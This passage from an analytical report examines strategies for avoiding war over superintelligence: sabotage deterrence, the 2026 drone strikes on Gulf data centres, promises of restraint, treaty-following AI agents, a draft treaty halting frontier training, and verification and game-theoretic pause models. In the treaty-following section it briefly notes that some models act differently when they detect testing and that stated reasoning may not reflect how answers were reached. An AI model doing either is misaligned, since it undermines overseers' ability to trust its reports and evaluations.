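Untraceable sabotage would carry less risk of retaliation but would be a poor warning. If A thought its training run had failed by accident, it would learn nothing about B's resolve, and if it blamed the wrong country, it might start a conflict with that country. To restrain A, B has to let it know that the damage was deliberate and that more will follow, which exposes B to retaliation.

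It is also unclear whether governments would see AI research as worth a war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would fight a nuclear-armed rival over research that still looked harmless. But they fear that a race would raise the risk of war in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Wildeford and Delaney note that most people regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such attitudes change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that spies and military hackers routinely prepare attacks on a rival's technology.

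That is probably true of spies, but political leaders decide whether to risk a war. According to Mazarr, American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If neither government expects a decisive moment, neither has much reason to threaten sabotage or to believe the other's threat.

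A frightened government could also steal the leading model instead of sabotaging it. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely do this. The defender who replied to them says theft is arguably a kind of MAIM attack, because it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft would also give the victim less reason to retaliate, since it destroys nothing. But it would do little to slow the race, because both countries would then have the dangerous system.

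### Attacks on data centres in the 2026 Iran war

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reported that the strikes disrupted about 60 of Amazon's services in the region and that banks, payment systems and delivery apps had outages.

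The strikes were part of Iran's retaliation against Gulf states that hosted American bases. Iran's Fars news agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the site in Bahrain because it supported enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, confirms that the American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including some intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's model Claude. Nobody has said publicly whether the strikes interrupted any of this work.

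The damage lasted much longer than the first reports suggested. Amazon's whole Bahrain region went offline in April after a second group of facilities failed. In July Iran said it had destroyed the company's main site there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). In September Amazon said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three zones in the Emirates. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company as saying that most customers had already moved elsewhere, some using backups. The Gulf's plans to become a centre for AI have also suffered. OpenAI had still not signed a lease for a huge planned complex in Abu Dhabi, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried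 by Hindustan Times.

These attacks support one premise of MAIM, that data centres are hard to defend. A much weaker country used drones to disable several of them for months. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, points out that an attacker can take a data centre fully offline by destroying some of its cooling equipment, without hitting the servers.

The attacks are much weaker evidence of whether the threat of sabotage would restrain a race. Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and it had not offered to spare the data centres if someone held back. It was already at war with the United States, and the data centres were in countries without nuclear weapons. Attacking a data centre in China or the United States in peacetime would be far riskier. Most customers moved easily, which also supports the critics, because a developer with spare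 compute elsewhere might resume its work fairly quickly.

Armies now have ordinary military reasons to attack data centres, a complication that the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction mostly leaves out. If China struck American-owned data centres in a war over Taiwan, Washington might not know whether the aim was to disrupt US forces or to cripple the US AI programme, and the two would call for different responses.

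### Protecting data centres or leaving them exposed

MAIM works only while AI projects remain easy to disrupt. Wildeford and Delaney expect countries to bury data centres, spread training over many sites and rebuild what they lose. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that projects can be protected but say this would take a long time and slow a developer down. In their view, a rival that fortified its projects and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions, which could justify a stronger response.

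Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite of threatening sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would hide, disperse and defend its own. It would also keep investing in AI to avoid falling behind, and closely monitor Chinese progress. Frelinger and Mueller likewise favour resilience. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, unevenly across different fields, so that no country is ever able to dominate the rest.

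If Mazarr is right, power shifts slowly and each side can safely let the other protect itself. If power could shift suddenly, protection would leave the country that was behind with no way to stop the leader, and its best chance to attack would be before the leader finished its work. The promise not to attack that he proposes would be hardest to keep during that period.

The war in the Gulf makes it harder to treat protection as a sign of hostile intent. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested in March 2026 that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defences. Their owners would want these against Iran, whatever they thought about superintelligence, and developers everywhere need good security against thieves. A MAIM agreement would therefore have to list which kinds of protection were acceptable, much as the ABM Treaty specified where each side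 could put its radars. For example, it might allow defences against drones but ban deep bunkers, though a data centre that can survive a drone attack is also somewhat harder for a rival to sabotage.

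## Promising not to exploit a lead: the restraint proposal

MAIM is a way to stop any country from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do if it seemed likely to gain one anyway. They ask whether it could convince its rivals in advance that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Under this strategy of restraint, the United States could still be the first to develop the technology.

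IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the case for MAIM into steps. The first is that China expects to be almost powerless if the United States alone has superintelligence. A believable promise of restraint would weaken that expectation and so give China less reason for sabotage. In the worked example of countries A and B, B had no reason to believe A's promise, because A could gain 370 by breaking it. The restraint proposal is meant to give B a reason. The promise would have to cover private developers as well as the government, because Chinese military researchers have treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power.

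### Four kinds of costly signal

A government proves little by saying it is peaceful, since a hostile one would say the same. A costly signal, an action the government would be unlikely to take if it were lying, is more convincing. Fearon described two kinds of costly signal in 1997. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more by distinguishing signals by when the cost arises and whether the government can avoid or recover it by keeping its word.

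| Signal | When the cost arises | If the government keeps its word | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A president publicly vows to respect other countries' sovereignty, and would lose face by breaking the vow |
| Sunk cost | Now | It has still paid | A government builds an expensive centre for testing AI |
| Instalment cost | Later | It still pays | A government commits itself to years of spending on tracking how data centres use their chips |
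| Reducible cost | Now | It recovers some or all of the cost | A government deposits assets abroad and forfeits them if it attacks |

The examples of testing centres and chip tracking come from *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Georgetown University's research centre CSET. Many real signals combine several kinds of cost. For example, if the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an instalment cost.

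Altman and Quek (2024) found almost no clear cases of sunk-cost signals. They argue that governments would rather spend the money on something useful, such as improving their chances of winning a war. Such military spending makes a threat more believable, but it would make a promise of restraint less believable.

### How large the penalty must be

Patell and Guest use a simple model to compare the four signals. In the model, A will soon have a decisive advantage over B, and B must decide whether to attack first. Each side would lose 100 in a war now. If A later dominates B, B loses 1,000. An aggressive government in A would gain 500 from dominating B, while a restrained one would gain nothing. If A leaves B alone, neither side gains or loses anything. B doesn't know which kind of government A has.

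If A could gain 500 from domination and accepts a penalty of 300 for breaking its promise, an aggressive government would still gain 200 by breaking it. It would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough and then attack. To prevent this, the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain. If the penalty is 600, even an aggressive government does better to keep its word. Both kinds of government would then make the promise and keep it, so B would learn nothing about A's intentions but would be safe anyway.

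A government can't prove its restraint by paying a sunk cost. A restrained government would pay up to 100 to avoid a war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 600, because peace would save it the 100 and give it the chance to gain 500 later. The aggressive government would therefore match any payment a restrained one was willing to make. Once it had the advantage, the money already spent would give it no reason to hold back. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the government owes them whether or not it attacks. A dominant country might also stop paying.

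A reducible cost can work if it is large enough. If A deposits 600 and would lose it by attacking, A has the same reason to keep its word as it would with a penalty of 600. But someone else already holds the deposit, so B does not have to rely on voters or foreign governments to punish A later. In experiments, Quek found that all four kinds of signal increased credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. This is encouraging, though governments have little experience using reducible costs to show restraint.

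### Why the penalty may not last

The penalty has to deter A even after A has become much stronger. Suppose A deposits money worth 600 to it today, and AI then makes A so rich that the same sum is worth only 60 to it, while domination is still worth 500. Damage to A's reputation may also matter less, because other countries punish a promise-breaker mainly by refusing to cooperate with it later, and a dominant country may no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

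Voters may not punish a broken promise either, especially if it was made to an enemy and breaking it seems to benefit their own country. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) cites experiments in which leaders suffered less political damage for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or none at all. One survey experiment that Patell and Guest cite was more favourable, but they still doubt that reputation would be enough.

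A's intentions may also change, which they call the type shift problem. The leaders who made the promise may lose office, or may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. Suppose later leaders would value domination at 800, so that a penalty of 600 no longer deters them. B loses 100 if it attacks, and risks losing 1,000 if it waits and such leaders take power, so it will wait only if it thinks the chance of that is 10 per cent or less. If each election has a 3 per cent chance of bringing them to power, the total risk passes 10 per cent at the fourth.

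Both problems make it harder to reassure a rival than to threaten one. As Yoder points out, a rising country becomes more willing to fight as it gets stronger, so rivals have good reason to take its threats seriously. Its peaceful behaviour is weaker evidence of what it will do later, because even a hostile country has reason to cooperate while it is weak. American observers faced this difficulty with China in the early 2000s. China was mostly cooperative, but a hostile China would have behaved the same way to protect its economic growth, so the United States remained unsure of China's intentions and hedged against both possibilities. If the United States now promised restraint in AI, Chinese observers would face the same difficulty.

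Yoder does not conclude that reassurance is impossible. One way to learn more about a rising country is to remove some of the constraints on it and see what it does. Mazarr suggests that the United States use new AI capabilities with restraint as they arrive. If each capability gave the country a real opportunity to exploit its rivals, passing up those opportunities would be better evidence of its intentions than a speech. But a patient aggressor might also pass them up to protect a much larger gain later.

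### Diplomacy and the power to start a war

Patell and Guest propose combining several measures because they do not expect any single one to be enough. The easiest is diplomacy. Regular talks would let the United States repeat its assurances as governments changed, and might reveal whether a rival was considering an attack. But a government can easily give private assurances it doesn't mean, and even sincere ones reflect only what today's leaders intend.

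Congress could also make it harder for a president to launch a first strike, an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents often use force without asking it. The Trump administration maintained that it did not need approval to bomb Iran in 2025. A law requiring the president to consult Congress first would give opponents a chance to object, and a president who ignored them would face a stronger political backlash.

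Such a law would need careful drafting. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack carried out by AI might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. A president could also act covertly, since existing law allows the White House to keep some operations from most of Congress indefinitely. Even a well-written law would not prevent an attack that Congress wanted.

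The Pentagon could also tell more members of Congress about secret weapons developed with AI. The defence secretary can currently restrict information about the most sensitive programmes to a handful of members. Wider oversight might reassure a rival, but announcing it could suggest that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

### AI that refuses to help

Stronger measures, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would make domination impossible, or at least very difficult, instead of only discouraging it. The United States might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to dominate a rival, or systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them for that purpose, even if the government orders it.

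Developers already publish documents, often called model specifications or constitutions, that set out how their systems should behave. They could add a rule requiring their systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter. This would be a modest signal of restraint even if the government could remove the rule, particularly if it had to do so publicly.

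*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) develops this idea further, proposing AI agents that generally obey their government but refuse to break a particular treaty. Suppose a treaty bans attacks on power grids, and an official tells such an agent to disable equipment at a foreign dam. The agent would first look for conflicts with the treaty, then work out what the relevant provisions could mean. If the text was unclear, it might consult the rulings of an arbitration body set up under the treaty. It would then estimate how likely the action was to breach the treaty, and refuse if the risk was above an agreed limit.

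Building the treaty's limits into AI agents could replace a check that governments may lose as they automate. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, while an AI agent loyal only to its government would be much less likely to do either. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. They also hope that built-in limits would reduce the need for intrusive inspections.

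It may be easier for an AI system to interpret the law than for people to know whether its written reasoning determines its behaviour. In 2025, AI-written legal arguments entered anonymously in a leading international law competition received average to superior marks. But Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying a rule of customary international law without having used it to reach their own answers. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

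*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that the proposal does not properly account for the underlying models being probabilistic. This matters a great deal if a government can keep repeating a forbidden order. If an agent wrongly accepts one forbidden order in 1,000, and the attempts are independent, a government that gives the order 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The government would also control the agent, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply retrain it to remove its refusals. If the treaty did not cover another department's agents, officials could give them the forbidden task instead. Rivals would therefore need to verify which models and instructions the United States was using, and that it had no others in secret.

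The guarantee would also have to survive as AI systems designed their successors. Each system could refuse to help build a successor that lacked it. But Patell and Guest warn that this could make it harder to correct a system that had gone wrong, and that someone could use the same technique to make harmful goals permanent.

Special hardware might one day prevent AI systems from having certain dangerous abilities, though its designers have said it could take several years to develop. Even with this hardware, a system that was good at ordinary science could help invent new weapons. To rule this out, the United States might have to give up much of the research that makes AI valuable.

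### Forfeits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also describe three measures that are more speculative. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of them today and might consider them only if the danger of a preventive war became much greater.

One way to back the promise is to put assets in escrow, where an independent third party holds them and the United States loses them if it breaks its promise. Money would work poorly because the United States would want it back eventually and could wait until then to attack. AI chips could stay abroad indefinitely, since American developers can use them over a network. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

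The United States might try to recover the chips by force, although it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. More fundamentally, the chips may no longer be worth enough to restrain it. Once AI had designed the weapons needed for domination, the United States might no longer need the computers it ran on. It could also build enough data centres at home that the ones abroad hardly mattered. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the American economy, but a country close to a decisive advantage could refuse to add to it.

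The United States would want a host that would not seize the chips over an unrelated quarrel, while its rivals would want one that would not give in to American pressure. Other countries might attack the chips, as Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in 2026. The United States would then lose its deposit without having broken its promise.

Another measure is to build "active shields", weapons that can be used only in defence, which Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s. For example, a missile might be unable to fire until its sensors detected an enemy attack. The United States could defeat this safeguard by feeding the sensors false evidence of an attack, while a rival could try to hide a real attack from them. A simpler lock might disable a missile whenever it entered a particular country's airspace, which would only require tracking the missile's location.

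Either way, rivals would need to know that the United States could not remove the locks and did not have enough ordinary weapons to attack with those alone. Like the missile defences that the ABM Treaty limited, the shields could also make a first strike safer. If the United States attacked with a few unrestricted weapons, the shields could legitimately shoot down whatever the victim fired back.

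The third measure would automatically destroy or lock important American assets after a first strike, for example by cutting off power to military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this with the snapback of UN sanctions in the Iran nuclear deal. The penalty would not depend on anyone's willingness to impose it. However, the United States could build new systems without the mechanism, and a rival could fake the evidence that triggers it.

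False alarms could make the arrangement a bad deal even for a restrained government. If the penalty is 600 and the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent each year, the expected loss over four years is about 111, which is more than the loss of 100 from a war. Letting officials cancel the penalty would reduce this danger, but it would also let an aggressive government escape the penalty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns more generally that commitments made through AI can make mistakes irreversible and can enable extortion and brinkmanship.

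### How much reassurance rivals need

Hendrycks and Khoja think no country could trust a promise not to exploit a lead. The main reason, which Delaney gives in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, is that once a country has a decisive advantage, others cannot make it honour its earlier promises.

This is a strong argument against relying on other countries to punish the United States after it has won. It is weaker against measures that would prevent an attack or trigger a penalty automatically, though these depend on technology that does not yet exist. Delaney still considers credible commitments the most promising way to reduce the risk of war over AI, and suggests better lie detection as one way to make commitments credible. A reliable lie detector could show that today's leaders meant what they said, but not what their successors would do.

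Patell and Guest agree that restraint would be very hard to demonstrate to a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. They are more optimistic because real governments are unlikely to be sure of either. In their model, if B is certain that A will gain the advantage, it must be at least 90 per cent confident in A's restraint. But suppose B thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50 per cent chance that A will get it. B then sees only a 30 per cent chance of being at A's mercy, so 67 per cent confidence in A's restraint is enough.

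Estimates of these chances vary widely. Delaney thinks that a country that alone had superintelligence would probably gain a decisive advantage, while a reader who had studied the question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent. If B agreed with that reader, it would not attack even if it expected the worst of A. B would also need less reassurance if it expected to catch up within a few years, since the promise would only have to hold until then.

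The answer also depends on what B would lose by acting. If B would lose 500 instead of 100 in a war with a nuclear power, it would hold back unless it thought the chance of domination was above 50 per cent. But if it could be sure of stopping A's project by sabotage and would lose only 20 by doing so, it would act on any risk above 2 per cent. A promise of restraint could therefore be enough to prevent a war but not sabotage.

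Patell and Guest argue that restraint would be in the United States' own interest because it would make a very damaging war less likely. This is their reply to Americans who may object to making concessions to adversaries. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war against the Soviet Union. In the model, a restrained government does not want to exploit its lead, so it loses nothing by promising not to, and it avoids a war that would lower its payoff by 100.

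That is a good defence of the promise, but the measures that make it believable may still have serious drawbacks. Yoder notes that even peaceful countries are often reluctant to limit their forces, because this can leave them exposed to other enemies. Weapons locked to reassure China might be less useful against a different attacker. Rivals might also use the threat of war to demand further promises, and Patell and Guest leave open how the United States could limit itself to reasonable ones.

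Current American policy conflicts with the restraint proposal. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, which argues for restraint, quotes the Trump administration's claim in its National Security Strategy that AI "will decide the future of military power". Quaranto's *Rethinking the AI Arms Race* reports that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a strategy in January 2026 to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". Rivals judging whether the United States would exploit a lead will probably take these statements seriously, because the officials who made them would have to carry out any policy of restraint.

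## The draft treaty to halt work on superintelligence

A promise of restraint would still let the United States build superintelligence first. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think nobody should build it until people know how to control it, which could take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty to halt the work until then. The researchers accept that neither the United States nor China would sign it today, but they wrote it to give governments a starting point if their leaders became much more frightened of AI.

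### What the treaty would ban

Developers measure the scale of a model's training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The treaty sets these limits:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in advance |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ to retrain a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

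Developers had already passed the main limit. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty allows exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

The treaty would enforce these limits by controlling chips, measuring their computing power against the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-H100 threshold,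 though the timetable in the treaty's appendix allows two years to find the smallest ones.

Inspectors would also monitor chip factories. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it does for its nuclear plants. The treaty's governing council could cap the number of chips made each year, whereas chip production would continue under Plan A, a proposed slowdown.

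Controlling chips would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ operations today. The treaty therefore bans research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips.

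To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and punish offenders. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, but think superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom.

### Vetoes and withdrawal

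The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later add other members. The council could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body would run the inspections, and its head could change the limits for up to 30 days if waiting would be dangerous.

A country that suspected another of cheating would first ask it for an explanation, due within five days. The council could then order a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. No country would face more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

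Because the council needs consensus, the United States or China could block a challenge inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty, which is a serious gap in the procedure. The veto would matter most for suspected secret sites, since inspectors would already be at the declared ones. Baruch tried to abolish the same kind of veto in 1946, and the negotiators of the Iran deal found a way around it.

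A country could leave the treaty on twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, so it would leave in a worse position than when it joined. Earlier treaties had no such rule, so Japan could build whatever ships it could afford after leaving the naval treaties, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty with everything it had learned. But if the United States or China decided to leave and keep its chips, the other members could stop it only by force.

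Scher and colleagues mention two stronger measures, which the draft leaves out to keep its demands modest. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips, or make chips that stop working unless several countries renew the chips' licences.

### The right to attack violators

Article XII of the treaty lets a member take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that anyone is violating, or is about to violate, the limits in order to develop superintelligence. The target could be a member or a country that never signed. The permitted actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres.

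A member must try measures such as sanctions before it attacks, except in an emergency. It must publicly state what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate if the attack stays within these rules. The council reviews each attack after it begins.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments would use force anyway if they understood the danger, so it is better to agree on rules for it. A clear threat might deter a violator, and a published list of aims would make it easier to recognise an attack that went too far.

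But the promise not to retaliate also makes it less risky to attack on a suspicion. In the earlier example of a country deciding whether to sabotage its rival at once or wait for better evidence, lowering the expected harm from retaliation made the country willing to attack even when waiting carried a much smaller risk of being too late. Article XII would therefore make attacks more likely unless the treaty's inspections also made waiting much safer.

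The attacker would also judge the evidence. The council could not criticise an attack by the United States or China without that country's consent. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter's text refers to an armed attack. Training a model is not an armed attack, and most Protective Actions would be preventive.

The draft cites the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges and the strikes of June 2025 as precedents. Neither ended Iran's programme, and American aims in the war of 2026 went beyond what Article XII would allow.

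The United States and China would each be likely to retaliate if the other bombed its data centres, even if both had signed the treaty. The article would probably have most effect on weaker countries outside the treaty, which have made no commitments under it and would be less able to retaliate. It comes close to authorising force against them. The draft also gives them a peaceful reason to join, because only members could buy AI chips or run large clusters.

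### How inspectors would check compliance

Intelligence agencies can find the largest data centres fairly easily from their size, heat and power lines. It is harder to tell what the chips inside are doing. In a working paper for RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer did the work it declared, test whether that work obeyed the rules, account for all other use of the same data centre, and make sure that no data centres are hidden. The paper describes six sources of evidence:

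| Source | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a record of its own work | Inspectors may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Separate devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Inspectors measure power use and rerun part of the declared work to see whether the totals match | Measurements are imprecise |
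| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in confidence | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, because they need little new technology. Baker and colleagues think a determined government could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers have done much more work on them.

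Methods that rely on staff work best when many people know about a project. Google's paper on its Gemini models, for example, lists 1,254 contributors. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so fewer could report it.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains how a country might prove its compliance without revealing its secrets. Its data centres would produce a digital fingerprint of the code and data they used. The fingerprint would not reveal the code or data, but it would no longer match if either were changed. The country would then send the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded. Computers there would compare the originals with the fingerprint, check them against the rules and report only the result. This would ease the trade-off between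 monitoring and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. New security features in AI chips would take longest, because nobody can examine the whole of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and countries would then need years to replace their old chips. Devices separate from the chips might take only months to design and install. The estimate assumes that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can train models across many small sites, both of which would make verification harder.

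Scher and colleagues would start the treaty before this technology is ready. Inspectors would work in the data centres, and operators would switch off any chips that the inspectors could not check. Operators could also connect chips with slower cables, which would be fast enough to run existing models but not to train large new ones. Starting early might require shutting down a good deal of useful computing.

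### What inspectors would miss

The RAND paper covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but the treaty's limits are much lower. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, 2,000 H100s running for two months could do ten times as much training as the treaty allows. If sensors could account for the work of a data centre with 100,000 H100s only to within 5 per cent, the operator could secretly use 5,000 of them and pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three days.

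Some chips are already hidden. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. They think investigators could find a cluster of 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about a cluster of 1,000, which could pass the limit in twelve days, and they expect clusters below 100 to be difficult to find.

A violation of this size would not necessarily be a disaster. With 2025 methods, it would produce a model weaker than some that anyone can already download, and superintelligence would probably take far more computing. The greater danger is a hidden cluster combined with secret research, because better algorithms would allow the same chips to produce a more capable model. Research is also the hardest activity to detect, since a few people with ordinary computers could look for an entirely different approach to AI.

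Verifying that nobody is using an existing model for banned research is much harder than verifying that nobody is training a new one. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so a treaty signed today would also have to control how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues warned that this would require more invasive monitoring.

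### When a country would choose to pause

Even good inspections would not save a treaty that its members wanted to break. In a paper from May 2026, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, argue that a country might pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, two countries each decide whether to race or pause. The result depends on four quantities:

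- Δ is the capability gap, or how far the leader is ahead.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that wins safely is worth 1 − W.
- C is the cost to each country if either loses control of its AI.
- σ is uncertainty. The larger it is, the less the leader's head start decides who wins.

Racing makes a country more likely to win, but a country that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the AI, a risk it would avoid by pausing. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

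If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). If only one races, racing multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), which is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

Take two equal countries with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 per cent, and it can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Racing alone stops being worthwhile when

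C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × ½ − 1,

which comes to about 1.6. In other words, each country will pause if it expects the other to pause, provided that losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If it expects the other to race, pausing would cut its own chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent, so it will pause only if C is at least 8.9.

The table compares this case with one in which W and σ are the same but the gap is 0.2, so the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice.

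| Outcome | Equal rivals | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Only the leader pauses | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Trust game: each does what it expects the other to do | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

A clear leader may pause alone because it will probably win even if it is careful. Its rival may race because taking risks is its best hope of catching up. Pausing becomes easier for both if the winner's advantage is smaller or the result is more uncertain. If σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds for equal rivals fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 2.2.

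### What happens if a pause means a halt

The model's "pause" is much milder than the draft treaty. One country still wins when both pause, so the pause is a slower race in which nobody loses control. The leader is so willing to pause because, if its rival pauses too, it keeps its 88 per cent chance of winning and gives up almost nothing. Under the treaty, it would give up that chance for decades.

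Suppose instead that a halt is worth 0.5 to each country, and that a country that halts cannot win. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, whether the country started ahead or behind, so each keeps the halt only if C is above about 2.3. This threshold now applies even to the leader, which in the original model would match its rival's pause however small C was.

The model also leaves out secret cheating and inspections. If C is 1, keeping the halt is worth 0.5 to a country and racing undetected is worth 0.7, so fear of losing control is not enough to deter cheating. But if the rival discovers the cheating early, both race as equals, which is worth only 0.275 to each. A country therefore does better to comply if it thinks the chance of being caught in time is above 47 per cent. Inspections could thus sustain a halt between governments that were only moderately afraid of AI.

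The threshold also depends on the 15 per cent risk. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk and gave a correspondingly smaller boost to speed, the threshold for equal rivals would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. In practice, leaders will act on what they believe about the risk, and they may disagree.

Roussel and colleagues see signs that fear of AI is growing. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI summit in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. They have good evidence that researchers and the public are worried, but much weaker evidence that the American and Chinese governments would give up a lead because of those worries.

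### What the first country to cheat would gain

In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that governments choosing between agreements ask which one would give the least advantage to the first country to break it. The guarantees would come from a secure processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could prove what the chip had done or stop it from doing banned work.

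In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each country and winning a race is worth U. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the first defector's chance of winning if it doesn't, both countries keep the agreement when

U × (1 − d) × w < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 per cent. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 per cent. When U is 1.5, a catastrophe risk above one-third deters cheating even if the defector is sure to win any race that ends safely. (The paper prints a different threshold here, which doesn't follow from its own inequality.)

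Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes cheating look less attractive than it is. Most governments would rather lose to a rival than see humanity destroyed. If losing without a catastrophe is worth 0.3, the limit drops from 74 to 68 per cent.

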